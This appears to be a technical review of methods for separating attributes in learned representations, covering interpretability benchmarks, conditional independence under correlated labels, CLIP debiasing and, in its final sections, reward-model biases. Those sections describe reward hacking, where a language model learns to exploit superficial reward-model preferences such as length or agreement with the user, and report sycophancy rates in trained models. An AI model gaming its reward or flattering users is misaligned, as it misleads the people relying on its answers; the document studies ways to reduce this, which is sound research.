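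Averaged over layers, the sparse autoencoders were one to four points less accurate than masks applied to individual numbers, for every attribute on both models. Improving the features in other ways may not narrow this gap. The training penalty in *C²R* (2026) makes autoencoders less likely to split one concept over several features, but it left their RAVEL scores about the same.

More flexible methods score higher. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that one team added a nonlinear function to DAS and reached 89%, 79% and 79% on Llama 3.1. A version trained with an extra small network did equally well. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method might learn the attribute itself instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

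Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced the same risk in *HyperDAS*. They trained a second network to choose, for each pair of texts, which tokens to swap and along which directions. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, their method scored 70.8% on Cause and 93.9% on Iso for cities, compared with 55.8% and 77.9% for MDAS.

The second network could have raised both scores without locating anything, by making a swap only when the question was about the target attribute. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues withheld the question's attribute from the network. For city names of three tokens, the network usually read the attribute from the last token of the source city but wrote it into the second-last token of the base city. If a component really holds the country, one would expect to read and write it in the same place. When Sun and colleagues made the network treat both texts alike, the average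 Disentangle score over the five entity types fell from 84.7% to 76.9%, close to the 76.0% of MDAS, although the score for cities did not fall.

HyperDAS, a different method applied to a different model, also found very similar directions for latitude and longitude. This supports the view that language models themselves store the two together.

### Where a component for language works

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find which cities a component works for, which an average score doesn't show. They swap a component between every pair of inputs and link two inputs if the swap gives the expected answer in both directions. They then search for groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.

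They first tried this on a small model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter is true or false. One component seemed to hold the final answer, but only about 78% of swaps worked. The component actually held C, which matched the final answer for most inputs in the largest bucket because "A and B" was false for them.

Li and colleagues then trained MDAS to isolate the language of cities in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. On held-out pairs, only 14.3% of swaps worked, and about 10% of pairs were linked. About 98% of swaps gave the right answer within each of two buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, but very few did among the remaining cities. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS kept the other attributes fixed only by collapsing its representation of language into a few coarse clusters.

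The evidence would also fit a component that holds no information, because when both cities are English-speaking, the right answer after the swap is still "English". In the logic task, by contrast, C was true for some inputs in the bucket and false for others, so many swaps had to change the answer.

The random directions in MIB offer a rough check. They scored 57% for language. If they got every question about the other attributes right, they must have been right on about 14% of the questions about language:

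0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 14% = 57%

This is almost exactly the 14.3% that Li and colleagues found for MDAS. The two experiments used different pairs of cities, so the match may be a coincidence. Running the bucketing method on random directions would show whether the English and Spanish buckets reveal anything about the component.

The result may also be due more to one training run than to Llama 3.1. DAS scored 70% for language in MIB, so it was right on at least 40% of the questions about language, even if it made no mistakes on the other attributes. But MDAS had similar trouble on Llama 2. When Jing Huang and colleagues tested it on familiar cities with new question wordings, its language component had an Iso of 90.3% and a Cause of only 20.0%.

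## What happens when the attributes are correlated

A city's country largely determines its language, so a component that holds the country also reveals a lot about the language. Many attributes are correlated like this, as length and quality often are in human ratings of chatbot replies. When attributes are correlated, even a perfect split leaves the two components dependent on each other. A penalty that pushes them towards independence, such as Qian and colleagues' mutual information term, removes information that one of them should keep.

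### Two labels that agree 90% of the time

Let the task label y and the attribute a each be 0 or 1, equally often, and let them agree in 90% of texts. Before y is known, the uncertainty about a is 1 bit. Afterwards it is

H(a | y) = −0.9 · log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so y and a share 0.53 bits. In a perfect split, g equals y and s equals a, so the components must share 0.53 bits too.

Suppose that a penalty drives this to zero while g still equals y. Then s must be independent of y, which limits what it can contain about a:

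I(s; a) ≤ I(s; y) + I(s; a | y) ≤ 0 + H(a | y) = 0.47 bits

At least 0.53 of the original 1 bit is lost, and accuracy falls sharply, to at most 60% for a probe that sees only s. Such a probe must predict a = 1 equally often for both values of y. Suppose it does so half the time. Among texts with y = 1, a is 1 in 90% and 0 in 10%, so the probe can be right on at most 50% + 10% = 60% of them. The same limit applies to texts with y = 0, and predicting a = 1 more or less often doesn't raise the average. An s that reaches 60% would reveal a for the 10% of texts where the labels disagree and for another 10% where they agree, and be blank for the rest.

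Because of the correlation, a fresh probe can predict a from even a perfect g with 90% accuracy, so a result far above chance doesn't prove that the split failed. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their probes on data without the correlation.

### Independence among examples with the same label

Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove the general result. If two attributes share any information, independent components can't both capture their attributes completely. Their remedy is to require independence only among examples that have the same value of an attribute:

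I(g; s | y) = 0 and I(g; s | a) = 0

The quantity on the left is the conditional mutual information,

I(g; s | y) = Σ p(g, s, y) · log₂ [ p(g, s | y) / (p(g | y) · p(s | y)) ]

which measures how much g and s reveal about each other once y is known. Perfect components meet both conditions. Among texts with y = 1, g is always 1, and a constant shares no information with anything. Likewise, s is constant among texts with the same a.

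The table compares this split with three faulty ones. Information is in bits.

| Split | y from g | a from s | I(g; s) | Given y | Given a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: g = y, s = a | 100% | 100% | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent: g = y, s mostly blank | 100% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Shortcut: g = a, s = a | 90% | 100% | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Leak: g = (y, a), s = a | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.47 | 0 |

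Only the perfect split meets both conditions, whereas the unconditional penalty prefers the mostly blank s. (Components that never vary would also meet the conditions, so training still needs the prediction losses.)

To apply this to a neural network, Funke and colleagues take all the examples in a batch with the same y, leave their g in place and shuffle their s. If g and s are independent given y, the shuffled pairs look like the real ones. The encoder trains against a discriminator that learns to distinguish the real pairs from the shuffled ones. They then repeat the procedure for a. As with other adversaries, the discriminator's failure doesn't prove that the conditions hold. The shuffling also works only for discrete attributes, and it takes longer as the number of attributes and values grows.

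### A task with an exact solution

Funke and colleagues first used a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Let y and a now be continuous quantities with a correlation of 0.8. The network sees x₁ = y + noise and x₂ = a + noise, and must estimate both quantities. The table gives the best estimate of y under each objective and the share of variance explained. (The results match noise with a tenth of the variance of y, although the paper states a hundredth.)

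| Objective | Estimate of y, up to scale | Correlation 0.8, as in training | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With independence | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditional independence | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With ordinary training, the estimate includes some of x₂ because a helps predict y when x₁ is noisy. This improves the result by one point during training but worsens it by more than three once the correlation disappears. Forced independence subtracts x₂ to cancel the correlation, which makes the estimate much worse on both correlated and uncorrelated data. Conditional independence uses only x₁, so it loses the one-point gain but performs equally well whatever the correlation.

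Noise matters here because a doesn't help a network predict y when the input shows y clearly. Funke and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of handwritten digits, each a 3 or an 8, that usually matched in training. They made the digits ambiguous by covering parts of them with grey patches. When the correlation changed, accuracy fell with ordinary training and with forced independence, but stayed much steadier with conditional independence.

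### Smiling men and women

Their most realistic test used photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They selected training images in which sex and smiling had a correlation of 0.8, so that most of the men smiled and most of the women did not. With balanced labels, this means the two labels match in 90% of the images, as in the earlier example. The table shows the share of faces each model got wrong.

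| Training | Women, not smiling (common) | Men, smiling (common) | Women, smiling (rare) | Men, not smiling (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss only | 4% | 5% | 33% | 49% |
| With independence | 24% | 28% | 11% | 26% |
| With conditional independence | 9% | 9% | 19% | 25% |

If all four groups were equally large, the average error would be 22.8% with ordinary training, 22.3% with forced independence and 15.5% with conditional independence. With the groups in their training proportions, it would be about 8%, 25% and 10%. Compared with ordinary training, conditional independence therefore loses about 2 percentage points of accuracy on data like the training set and gains about 7 when the correlation disappears. Its error on rare combinations is still more than twice its error on common ones.

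Funke and colleagues also measured the mutual information between the two components on uncorrelated faces, using models with one number per component. It was 0.30 with ordinary training, 0.11 with the unconditional independence penalty and 0.04 with conditional independence. The unconditional penalty is designed to make the components independent, but on uncorrelated faces it left them more dependent than conditional independence did.

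### Correlations inside a label

The method needs labels for the attributes involved, and someone has to decide which correlations the model should ignore. Even correct labels can be too coarse, as Hu and Chen (2026) point out in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*. They trained networks to tell whether a coloured digit was odd or even. Individual digits also had typical colours, so among the even digits, an 8 might be mostly one colour and a 4 mostly another. If g and s must be independent among even digits, g can't identify the digit while s identifies the colour. But a network that can't tell an 8 from similar odd digits has trouble recognising it as even.

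On test images with reversed correlations, ordinary training reached 79.2% accuracy, while Funke and colleagues' method reached only 58.5%. Hu and Chen's method, which groups similar examples within each label during training and requires independence within each group, reached 85.2%. On three datasets of human activity recorded by sensors, where Hu and Chen had not added correlations, Funke and colleagues' method stayed within a percentage point of ordinary training.

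*CAD-VAE* (2025) adds a third component to hold the information that two attributes share. It then penalises only the dependence between the two attributes' own components that remains once the shared component is known.

### Learning from correlated images without labels

In an earlier study, *Is Independence all you need?*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 2,880 variational autoencoders without attribute labels, on images with known factors such as an object's size, its colour and the viewing angle. They used six methods designed to give each factor its own number in the representation. In each training set they correlated one pair of factors, at up to three strengths, and left the others independent.

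To score a pair of factors, they trained decision trees to predict each factor from the representation. The score is high if both predictions rely heavily on the same numbers. Each cell in the table gives an average over 180 models, with the median for the uncorrelated pairs in brackets.

| Images and correlated pair | Strong | Medium | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes: size, viewing angle | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
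| Flat shapes: orientation, position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| Robot arm: two joints | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

Träuble and colleagues report average scores but not how many models learned the correlation. On average, stronger correlations led to more entanglement in every dataset, but the effect was large only for the 3D shapes. Common overall measures of disentanglement showed no clear trend, probably because they average over all the factors and only one pair was entangled.

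In the 3D shapes, one number typically followed size and angle as they changed together, and another captured departures from that pattern. A push for independence should produce this result, because the sum and difference of two positively correlated quantities are uncorrelated when the quantities have equal variance. Träuble and colleagues prove that a model that assumes independent numbers can fit correlated data perfectly only by mixing the factors.

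Träuble and colleagues removed much of the entanglement using a few labels. They found the two entangled numbers, fitted a linear regression from them to the true size and angle, and replaced the numbers with the regression's predictions. With 100 labelled images, the score for the strongest correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only slightly further, to 0.15. For the medium correlation, 100 labels lowered the score from 0.26 to 0.10, almost the level of the uncorrelated pairs.

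The linear repair can fail for factors such as colour, which have no natural order. A small neural network with 1,000 labels lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, but it lowered the score for colour and angle only from 0.25 to 0.20.

Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked better than assuming that all factors vary independently, even without labels for which factor had changed. Models trained on such pairs often separated the factors perfectly, even when the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data.

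### Correcting CLIP after training

CLIP is a pre-trained model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space, where a picture lies close to its description. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested methods that correct these vectors after CLIP produces them, much as the erasure methods do for text. Their hardest test was UrbanCars, a dataset from *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Its 8,000 training images are split equally between urban and country cars. In each image, the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car.

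Mertia and colleagues' counts of image pairs imply that the background and the object each match the car about 95% of the time. Both conflict with it in only about 20 training images. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), an image classifier trained on UrbanCars lost 8.3 points of accuracy when only the background conflicted, 10.1 when only the object did, and 61.4 when both did. *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* had found that reducing a model's reliance on one such shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

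Mertia and colleagues report the lowest accuracy within each of three sets of groups: those with a conflicting background, those with a conflicting object, and those where both conflict. The last figure, the worst joint accuracy, matters most here. They used two classifiers. The cosine classifier involves no training and picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of an urban car", has the vector closest to the image's. The linear classifier learns from the training images.

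The main corrections they tested come from Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*. PRISM asks a language model which irrelevant attributes tend to accompany each class and has it describe scenes with every combination. It then learns a projection that brings descriptions of the same class together across attributes, and keeps descriptions of different classes apart when they share an attribute. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, puts the text vectors of the attributes into the columns of a matrix B and removes all their directions:

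P = I − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ

The dataset's creators produced the link between cows and country cars when they assembled the images, so the language model can't easily guess the second object. Mertia and colleagues therefore also ran both methods with expert-written prompts that named the true attributes.

| Correction | Cosine, worst joint | Linear, worst joint | Linear, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 38.71% | 81.18% |
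| PRISM, attributes from language model | 1.61% | 3.23% | 61.49% |
| PRISM, true attributes | 30.65% | 17.74% | 67.94% |
| PRISM-mini, attributes from language model | 6.45% | 11.29% | 73.79% |
| PRISM-mini, true attributes | 9.68% | 20.97% | 76.61% |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 81.18% | 81.18% | 90.59% |

Using the true attributes helped in every case, but with the linear classifier, the corrected vectors still did much worse than the uncorrected ones. The percentages are consistent with groups of only 62 images, so the differences in worst joint accuracy are imprecise. But overall accuracy also fell, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

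Mertia and colleagues suggest that the directions for background and object overlap (their cosine similarity is 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other behind. This can't fully explain the results for PRISM-mini, because its formula removes every direction in B however much they overlap. They also suggest that the corrections remove information about the class, which fits better. The text vectors for a city street and an urban car probably have a lot in common, so deleting the first would damage the second. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) describe a similar problem with training penalties in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, where the penalties can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

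The result doesn't rule out a benefit from knowing each image's true attributes, because the prompts only named the attributes. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, a method that used attribute labels for every image and trained for good performance on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 80.5%. Some corrections of CLIP also did better with the cosine classifier. The best existing one reached a worst joint accuracy of 61.29%, well above the uncorrected linear classifier.

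Mertia and colleagues' own method doesn't require knowing the attributes. It is based on the observation that when CLIP gives very similar vectors to an urban and a country car, the images usually share something other than the car. Of the 16 million pairs of an urban and a country car in the training data, 18.1% have the same kind of background or object. Among the 986 pairs with the most similar vectors, 94.8% do.

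The method learns one matrix W that transforms every image vector. With s_ij for the cosine similarity of images i and j after the transformation, the loss is

L = average of max(0, s_ij − m_push) + average of max(0, m_pull − s_ij)

The first average covers very similar pairs from different classes and pushes them apart until their similarity falls to m_push. The second covers dissimilar pairs from the same class and pulls them together until their similarity reaches m_pull. Both are necessary. In single runs with the linear classifier, worst joint accuracy was 48.39% with only the first, 6.45% with only the second and 83.87% with both.

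The method doesn't split the vector into components, and Mertia and colleagues did not train a probe to check whether the background could still be recovered. The choice of encoder mattered about as much as the correction. DINOv3, a model trained only on images, reached a worst joint accuracy of 80.65% without the correction and 83.87% with it.

PRISM had mixed results on datasets with one misleading attribute. On photographs of actions, where all but 1% of the training images showed the action in its typical place, it raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 70.42% to 81.69%. On photographs of land and water birds against misleading backgrounds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.67% to 64.79%.

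## Reward models that separate several biases or unknown ones

A reward model scores a language model's replies, and developers use the scores to train the language model. If the reward model favours something superficial, the language model learns to produce more of it, a problem known as reward hacking. Many reward models favour long replies, a bias that developers can measure by counting words. Reward models also favour formatting, confident wording and agreement with the user, and they may have biases that nobody has identified. A method needs information beyond the texts themselves to separate all these biases from quality.

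### Why the texts alone are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can reliably separate the factors behind a dataset using only the data, even in the easiest case, where the factors vary independently of each other.

Suppose that replies differ only in accuracy q and length l, which are independent and follow the same normal distribution. Define two other quantities:

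u = (q + l)/√2 and v = (q − l)/√2

These are also independent and follow the same normal distribution, and anyone who knows u and v can work out q and l. We can therefore describe the replies as generated from an accuracy and a length, or equally well from u and v. A representation that separates q from l mixes u with v, and vice versa. Because both descriptions imply the same replies with the same frequencies, even unlimited data can't show which pair a method should separate.

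The proof extends this to other continuous distributions. It replaces each factor with its percentile, turns the percentiles into normally distributed numbers, rotates them as above and converts them back. There are infinitely many such rotations. The theorem covers only independent factors, but Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent ones.

Separation may still succeed in practice if the data have some special structure and the network happens to favour it. To see how often this happens, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained over 12,000 autoencoders on seven image datasets, using six methods. They report in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well models separated the factors. Training settings and random seeds seemed to matter more. Settings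 that worked on one dataset beat a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, and they found no way to recognise a good model without labels.

### When the bias can be measured

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove two positive results by assuming extra information. In the first, this is a surrogate S, a measured stand-in for the bias, such as a reply's word count. They assume that hidden variables Z determine each text T (a prompt with its reply):

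T = m(Z) and Z_i = f_i(causes of Z_i, noise)

The function m must be invertible, so all the variables can be recovered from the text. Some of them, Z_S, depend on the surrogate. The others, Z_C, are independent of it and form the general component. Variables in Z_C may influence those in Z_S, but not the reverse.

Theorem 1 shows that Z_C is recoverable if every event that involves the variables in Z_S is more likely for some value of the surrogate than for another. For example, suppose replies vary in accuracy and amount of detail, and only detail is related to word count. Long replies are more likely than short ones to contain at least five examples, but equally likely to be accurate. If the probability of every event involving detail varies with word count, a component with the same distribution at every word count can't contain detail. A model that fits the data and has such a component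 therefore recovers Z_C, up to an invertible transformation.

Ng and colleagues say that two values of the surrogate are enough, but with continuous variables and only two values the condition can't hold. Suppose that detail averages −1 in short replies and +1 in long ones, with the same normal spread. The event "detail is between −1 and 1" is then equally likely in both. The component

accuracy + |detail|

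has the same distribution in short and long replies, yet it contains information about detail. Other distributions don't avoid the problem. One can always combine some outcomes that are more common in short replies with others that are more common in long ones by the same amount. A surrogate with many values, such as the exact word count, rules out this particular example. But the condition has to hold for every event involving Z_S, which is hard to check for real texts.

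Even if the condition holds, the method may discard some information about real quality. Thorough answers tend to be both better and longer. Because thoroughness is correlated with word count, it belongs to Z_S, and a reward model that uses only Z_C can't reward it.

### When only different raters are available

Theorem 2 needs no measurement of the bias. It uses scores from several raters, each of whom cares about only some of the hidden variables. Rater k's score is

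R_k = W_k · Z + noise

where the weights W_k are zero for everything the rater ignores. The theorem shows that the variables used by every rater are recoverable as a group. It requires scores whose distribution determines its parameters, as a normal distribution does, and enough variety in the texts. There must also be at least as many raters with linearly independent weights as there are variables. Finally, raters who use the same variables must not all weight them in a fixed proportion, such as accuracy always counting exactly twice as much as clarity.

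By a corollary, the shared variables are exactly the unbiased ones when every rater cares about all the unbiased variables and no bias is common to all raters. Suppose three raters all value accuracy and clarity, but one also likes long replies, another likes bullet points and the third likes jokes. Only accuracy and clarity are common to all three, so the method should keep these. (With five variables, it would need at least five raters.) It would also keep a confident tone if all the raters liked one, and it would lose clarity if one rater didn't care about it.

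Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a bias everyone shares looks the same as real quality. This is a serious limitation, because most raters may well prefer confident or agreeable replies. The proof also covers only solutions with no more variables than the true one, and a developer wouldn't know that number. Ng and colleagues have not tested this version.

### Testing the version with a surrogate

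Their method for the first case, CARD, trains an autoencoder in which BERT turns each text into a vector Ẑ and GPT-2 rebuilds the text from it. The loss is

L = −E[log p(T | Ẑ)] + β · KL(q(Ẑ | T) ‖ p(Ẑ | S)) + λ · HSIC(Ẑ_C, S)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the encoder's vectors close to a learned distribution in which only Ẑ_S responds directly to the surrogate. The third penalises any remaining dependence between Ẑ_C and the surrogate. A small network then learns, from pairs of replies in which one was preferred, to score replies using only Ẑ_C.

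On artificial data with known variables, Ng and colleagues predicted the true Z_C from the recovered one and vice versa. The average R² was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

They then added a bias to a set of factual questions in which the user suggests an answer and the correct reply is always preferred. In training, they added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred replies when the user's suggestion was correct, and to 20% of the rejected replies when it was wrong. They varied these percentages in the test data. Another experiment used shoe reviews. In the training data, positive reviews were about colour and negative ones about size, and they weakened or reversed this link in the test data. The table shows each model's accuracy on its worst test set.

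| Reward model | Agreement with user | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Ordinary, on BERT's vectors | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier method | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD is clearly the least affected by the planted biases, although it isn't very accurate. On the factual questions, its accuracy stayed within five points of that of a model trained without the planted phrase. Even that model was therefore right at most about 68% of the time on the test set where CARD did worst.

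The shoe reviews show how the method can lose quality. If the training data linked colour perfectly with positive reviews, then sentiment depended completely on the surrogate and belonged to Z_S. A perfect Ẑ_C would contain no sentiment, and the reward model could do no better than chance. CARD would then have reached 60% because the separation was incomplete.

An ablation on the same reviews suggests that much of the gain came from something other than removing Ẑ_S. A reward model that used the whole of Ẑ already reached 55%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Using only Ẑ_C added five points. It also reduced a measure of reliance on colour and size from 0.42 to 0.15, so removing Ẑ_S had some effect on the bias itself.

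### Naming the coordinates

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, use both measurements and edited replies to separate seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. They work with finished reward models, whose last step is a weighted sum of the hidden vector h:

r(x) = wᵀh(x) + b

BiasReducer changes only the weights w. It first trains an encoder on the differences between the hidden vectors of preferred and rejected replies, h(x⁺) − h(x⁻). For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the encoder outputs 256 coordinates and keeps the 128 largest, and a decoder rebuilds the difference from those. BiasReducer reserves one coordinate for each attribute.

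To give the coordinates their meanings, Liu, Miao and colleagues measure each attribute in the text, for example by counting words. Let c_k(a) be the correlation between coordinate k and the measured difference in attribute a. One loss makes attribute a's own coordinate correlate with it more strongly than any other coordinate does. Another penalises leakage into the other named coordinates:

L_leak(a) = Σ c_b(a)², summed over the attributes b other than a

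This penalty conflicts with accuracy when attributes are correlated, as verbosity and length are. The independence penalty in the experiment with smiling men and women has the same problem.

Measured differences also can't show what happens when only one attribute of a reply changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues therefore rewrote replies to be, for example, longer or shorter. An additional loss trains the length coordinate to rise when a reply gets longer, fall when it gets shorter, and change more than the other coordinates. Rewriting may also leave marks, such as characteristic phrasing, that appear whether the reply gets longer or shorter. An extra "artifact" coordinate captures these marks to keep them out of the length coordinate.

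### Changing the weights

For each attribute, BiasReducer calculates the covariance C between the hidden vector and the attribute's coordinate, much as LEACE does, and changes the weights to

w′ = w − λ · (wᵀC / CᵀC) · C

With λ = 1, the new score has zero covariance with the coordinate. BiasReducer uses the λ, up to 2, that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most two points.

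The change can affect more than the named attribute. Let the hidden vector contain just length and accuracy, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the reward model weight them equally, with w = (1, 1). If the length coordinate is perfect, C = (1, 0.5). With λ = 1,

w′ = (1, 1) − (1.5 / 1.25) · (1, 0.5) = (−0.2, 0.4)

The score no longer rises with length. But the weight on accuracy has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and the reward model now penalises length directly to cancel the advantage long replies get from being more accurate. If the second number were confidence instead of accuracy, the same change would be welcome because it would reduce two biases at once.

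For each new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly they affect the scores, without using human preferences from that dataset. One version corrects for the top attribute, and another combines up to four corrections. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
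| Original | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retrained with RRM, an earlier method | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| BiasReducer, one correction | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

These are large gains for such a small change to the model. But Arena-StyleConflict consists entirely of pairs in which people preferred the shorter reply, so a model that always chose the shorter one would score 100%. Some of the gain may therefore come from penalising length. For one model, BiasReducer set λ for length to 1.5 on this test, well past the point of zero covariance. Testing on a matching set of pairs in which people preferred the longer reply would show how large this effect is.

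Training language models with the corrected rewards gives better evidence that the correction helps. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the replies to 100 new prompts. The judge found 74% of replies needlessly wordy with the original and 58% with the corrected one. Average quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. With a Llama model, wordiness fell from 70% to 55% and quality stayed the same. Sycophancy fell from 8% to 4% for Qwen and from 11% to 3% for Llama, though each of these percentages represents only a few replies.

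### Do the coordinates need to be separate?

The ablations show how much the gains depend on separating the attributes. The last three columns give the average gain, in percentage points, from combining up to four corrections.

| Training of the coordinates | Correlation with own attribute | Leakage | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.55 | 0.08 | +8.3 | +18.0 | +6.9 |
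| Without measured attributes | 0.17 | 0.31 | +7.1 | +13.7 | +2.8 |
| Without edited replies | 0.53 | 0.08 | +6.6 | +14.7 | +5.8 |
| Without artifact coordinate's loss | 0.55 | 0.09 | +6.7 | +15.3 | +6.1 |

Without the measured attributes, the coordinates hardly follow the attributes they are named after and leak much more. Most of the gain on the first two benchmarks remains, but more than half of the gain on JudgeBiasBench disappears. Accurate coordinates therefore seem to matter more on JudgeBiasBench, which has seven subsets, each about a different bias. BiasReducer chooses corrections for each subset. This ablation removes both the leakage penalty and the other loss on measured attributes, so it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

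The effect of the artifact coordinate's loss varies by model. Removing it reduced the gain on JudgeBiasBench from 5.9 points to 0.4 for InternLM2-7B but improved all three results for GRM-3B.

A single correction achieves about three quarters of the four-correction gain on RM-Bench-Hard and almost 90% on the other two benchmarks, possibly because the corrections overlap. Correcting for length also changes how the reward model responds to anything correlated with length, as in the example with length and accuracy.

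Using the direction along which the decoder adds an attribute's coordinate, instead of the covariance, gave average gains of only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The gains may be small because removing an attribute without its correlates does little, or because the decoder's direction matches the attribute poorly. Changing the weights along that direction also doesn't guarantee zero covariance.

### Removing style and the rest together

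*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method from an overlapping team, gives more direct evidence about treating biases as separate. The paper introduces 784 pairs of legal answers, each with a good answer and a flawed version of about the same length. The flaw might be an invented court case, a missing part of a legal test or an omitted caveat. Together with 419 existing pairs on general topics, these form a benchmark covering 13 types of flaw. Eight reward models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time.

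For each of the three or four types on which a model did worst, HARVE takes the training pairs where the model preferred the flawed answer. It averages the differences between their hidden vectors to get a direction v_k. It then reduces the reward weights' component along all these directions:

w′ = w − α · Pw

P is the projection onto the span of the directions, and α was between 1.1 and 2.5. Each direction comes from only about nine pairs on average. Even so, accuracy on the targeted types rose by an average of 21 points according to the paper's text, or 24 according to its main table. Accuracy on the other types rose by about one point. According to the text, it rose for all eight models, but in the table it fell slightly for three.

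Liu, Bo and colleagues then estimated a style direction from the difference between the longest and the shortest good answers, and split each direction v_k into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it. The table gives the change in accuracy on the targeted types, in percentage points, after removing each part.

| Reward model | Style alone | Remainder alone | Full direction |
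|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion parameters | −15.4 | +3.9 | +19.6 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3 billion | +8.6 | +2.8 | +27.3 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | +0.4 | +8.3 | +8.7 |
| Average of all eight | −0.8 | +5.3 | +16.7 |

On average, removing the full direction helped more than three times as much as the two separate removals combined. Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from "jointly interacting" directions rather than independent biases.

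The result is a good reason to remove several cues at once, but it could occur without any interaction between them. The reward is a weighted sum, so removing two perpendicular directions changes the score by exactly the sum of the separate changes. Changes in accuracy need not add up, because a pair counts as correct only when the good answer scores higher. Suppose that, relative to the good answer, a flawed answer gains 1 point for its polish and 1 point for an invented citation, and loses 0.5 for its error. The flawed answer wins by 1.5 points. Removing either bonus leaves it 0.5 ahead, while removing both puts it 0.5 behind. The two biases are independent, but the pair is still judged incorrectly if only one is removed. For the largest model, the effects on accuracy do add up.

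The style direction is also an imperfect measure of bias. It comes from good answers, and the longer ones may be better explained as well as more polished. This could be why removing the direction harmed the smaller InternLM2 model so much, both on the targeted types and on the others, where accuracy fell by 11.2 points.

Neither method's tests measure whether correcting one bias changes the others. Liu, Miao and colleagues could check this with the edited replies they already have. After correcting a reward model for length, they could compare its scores for confident and less confident versions of the same reply, much as RAVEL's Iso score measures whether a city's other attributes stay the same after a swap. If the gap between those scores changed as much as the gap between long and short versions, the length correction would not be specific to length.
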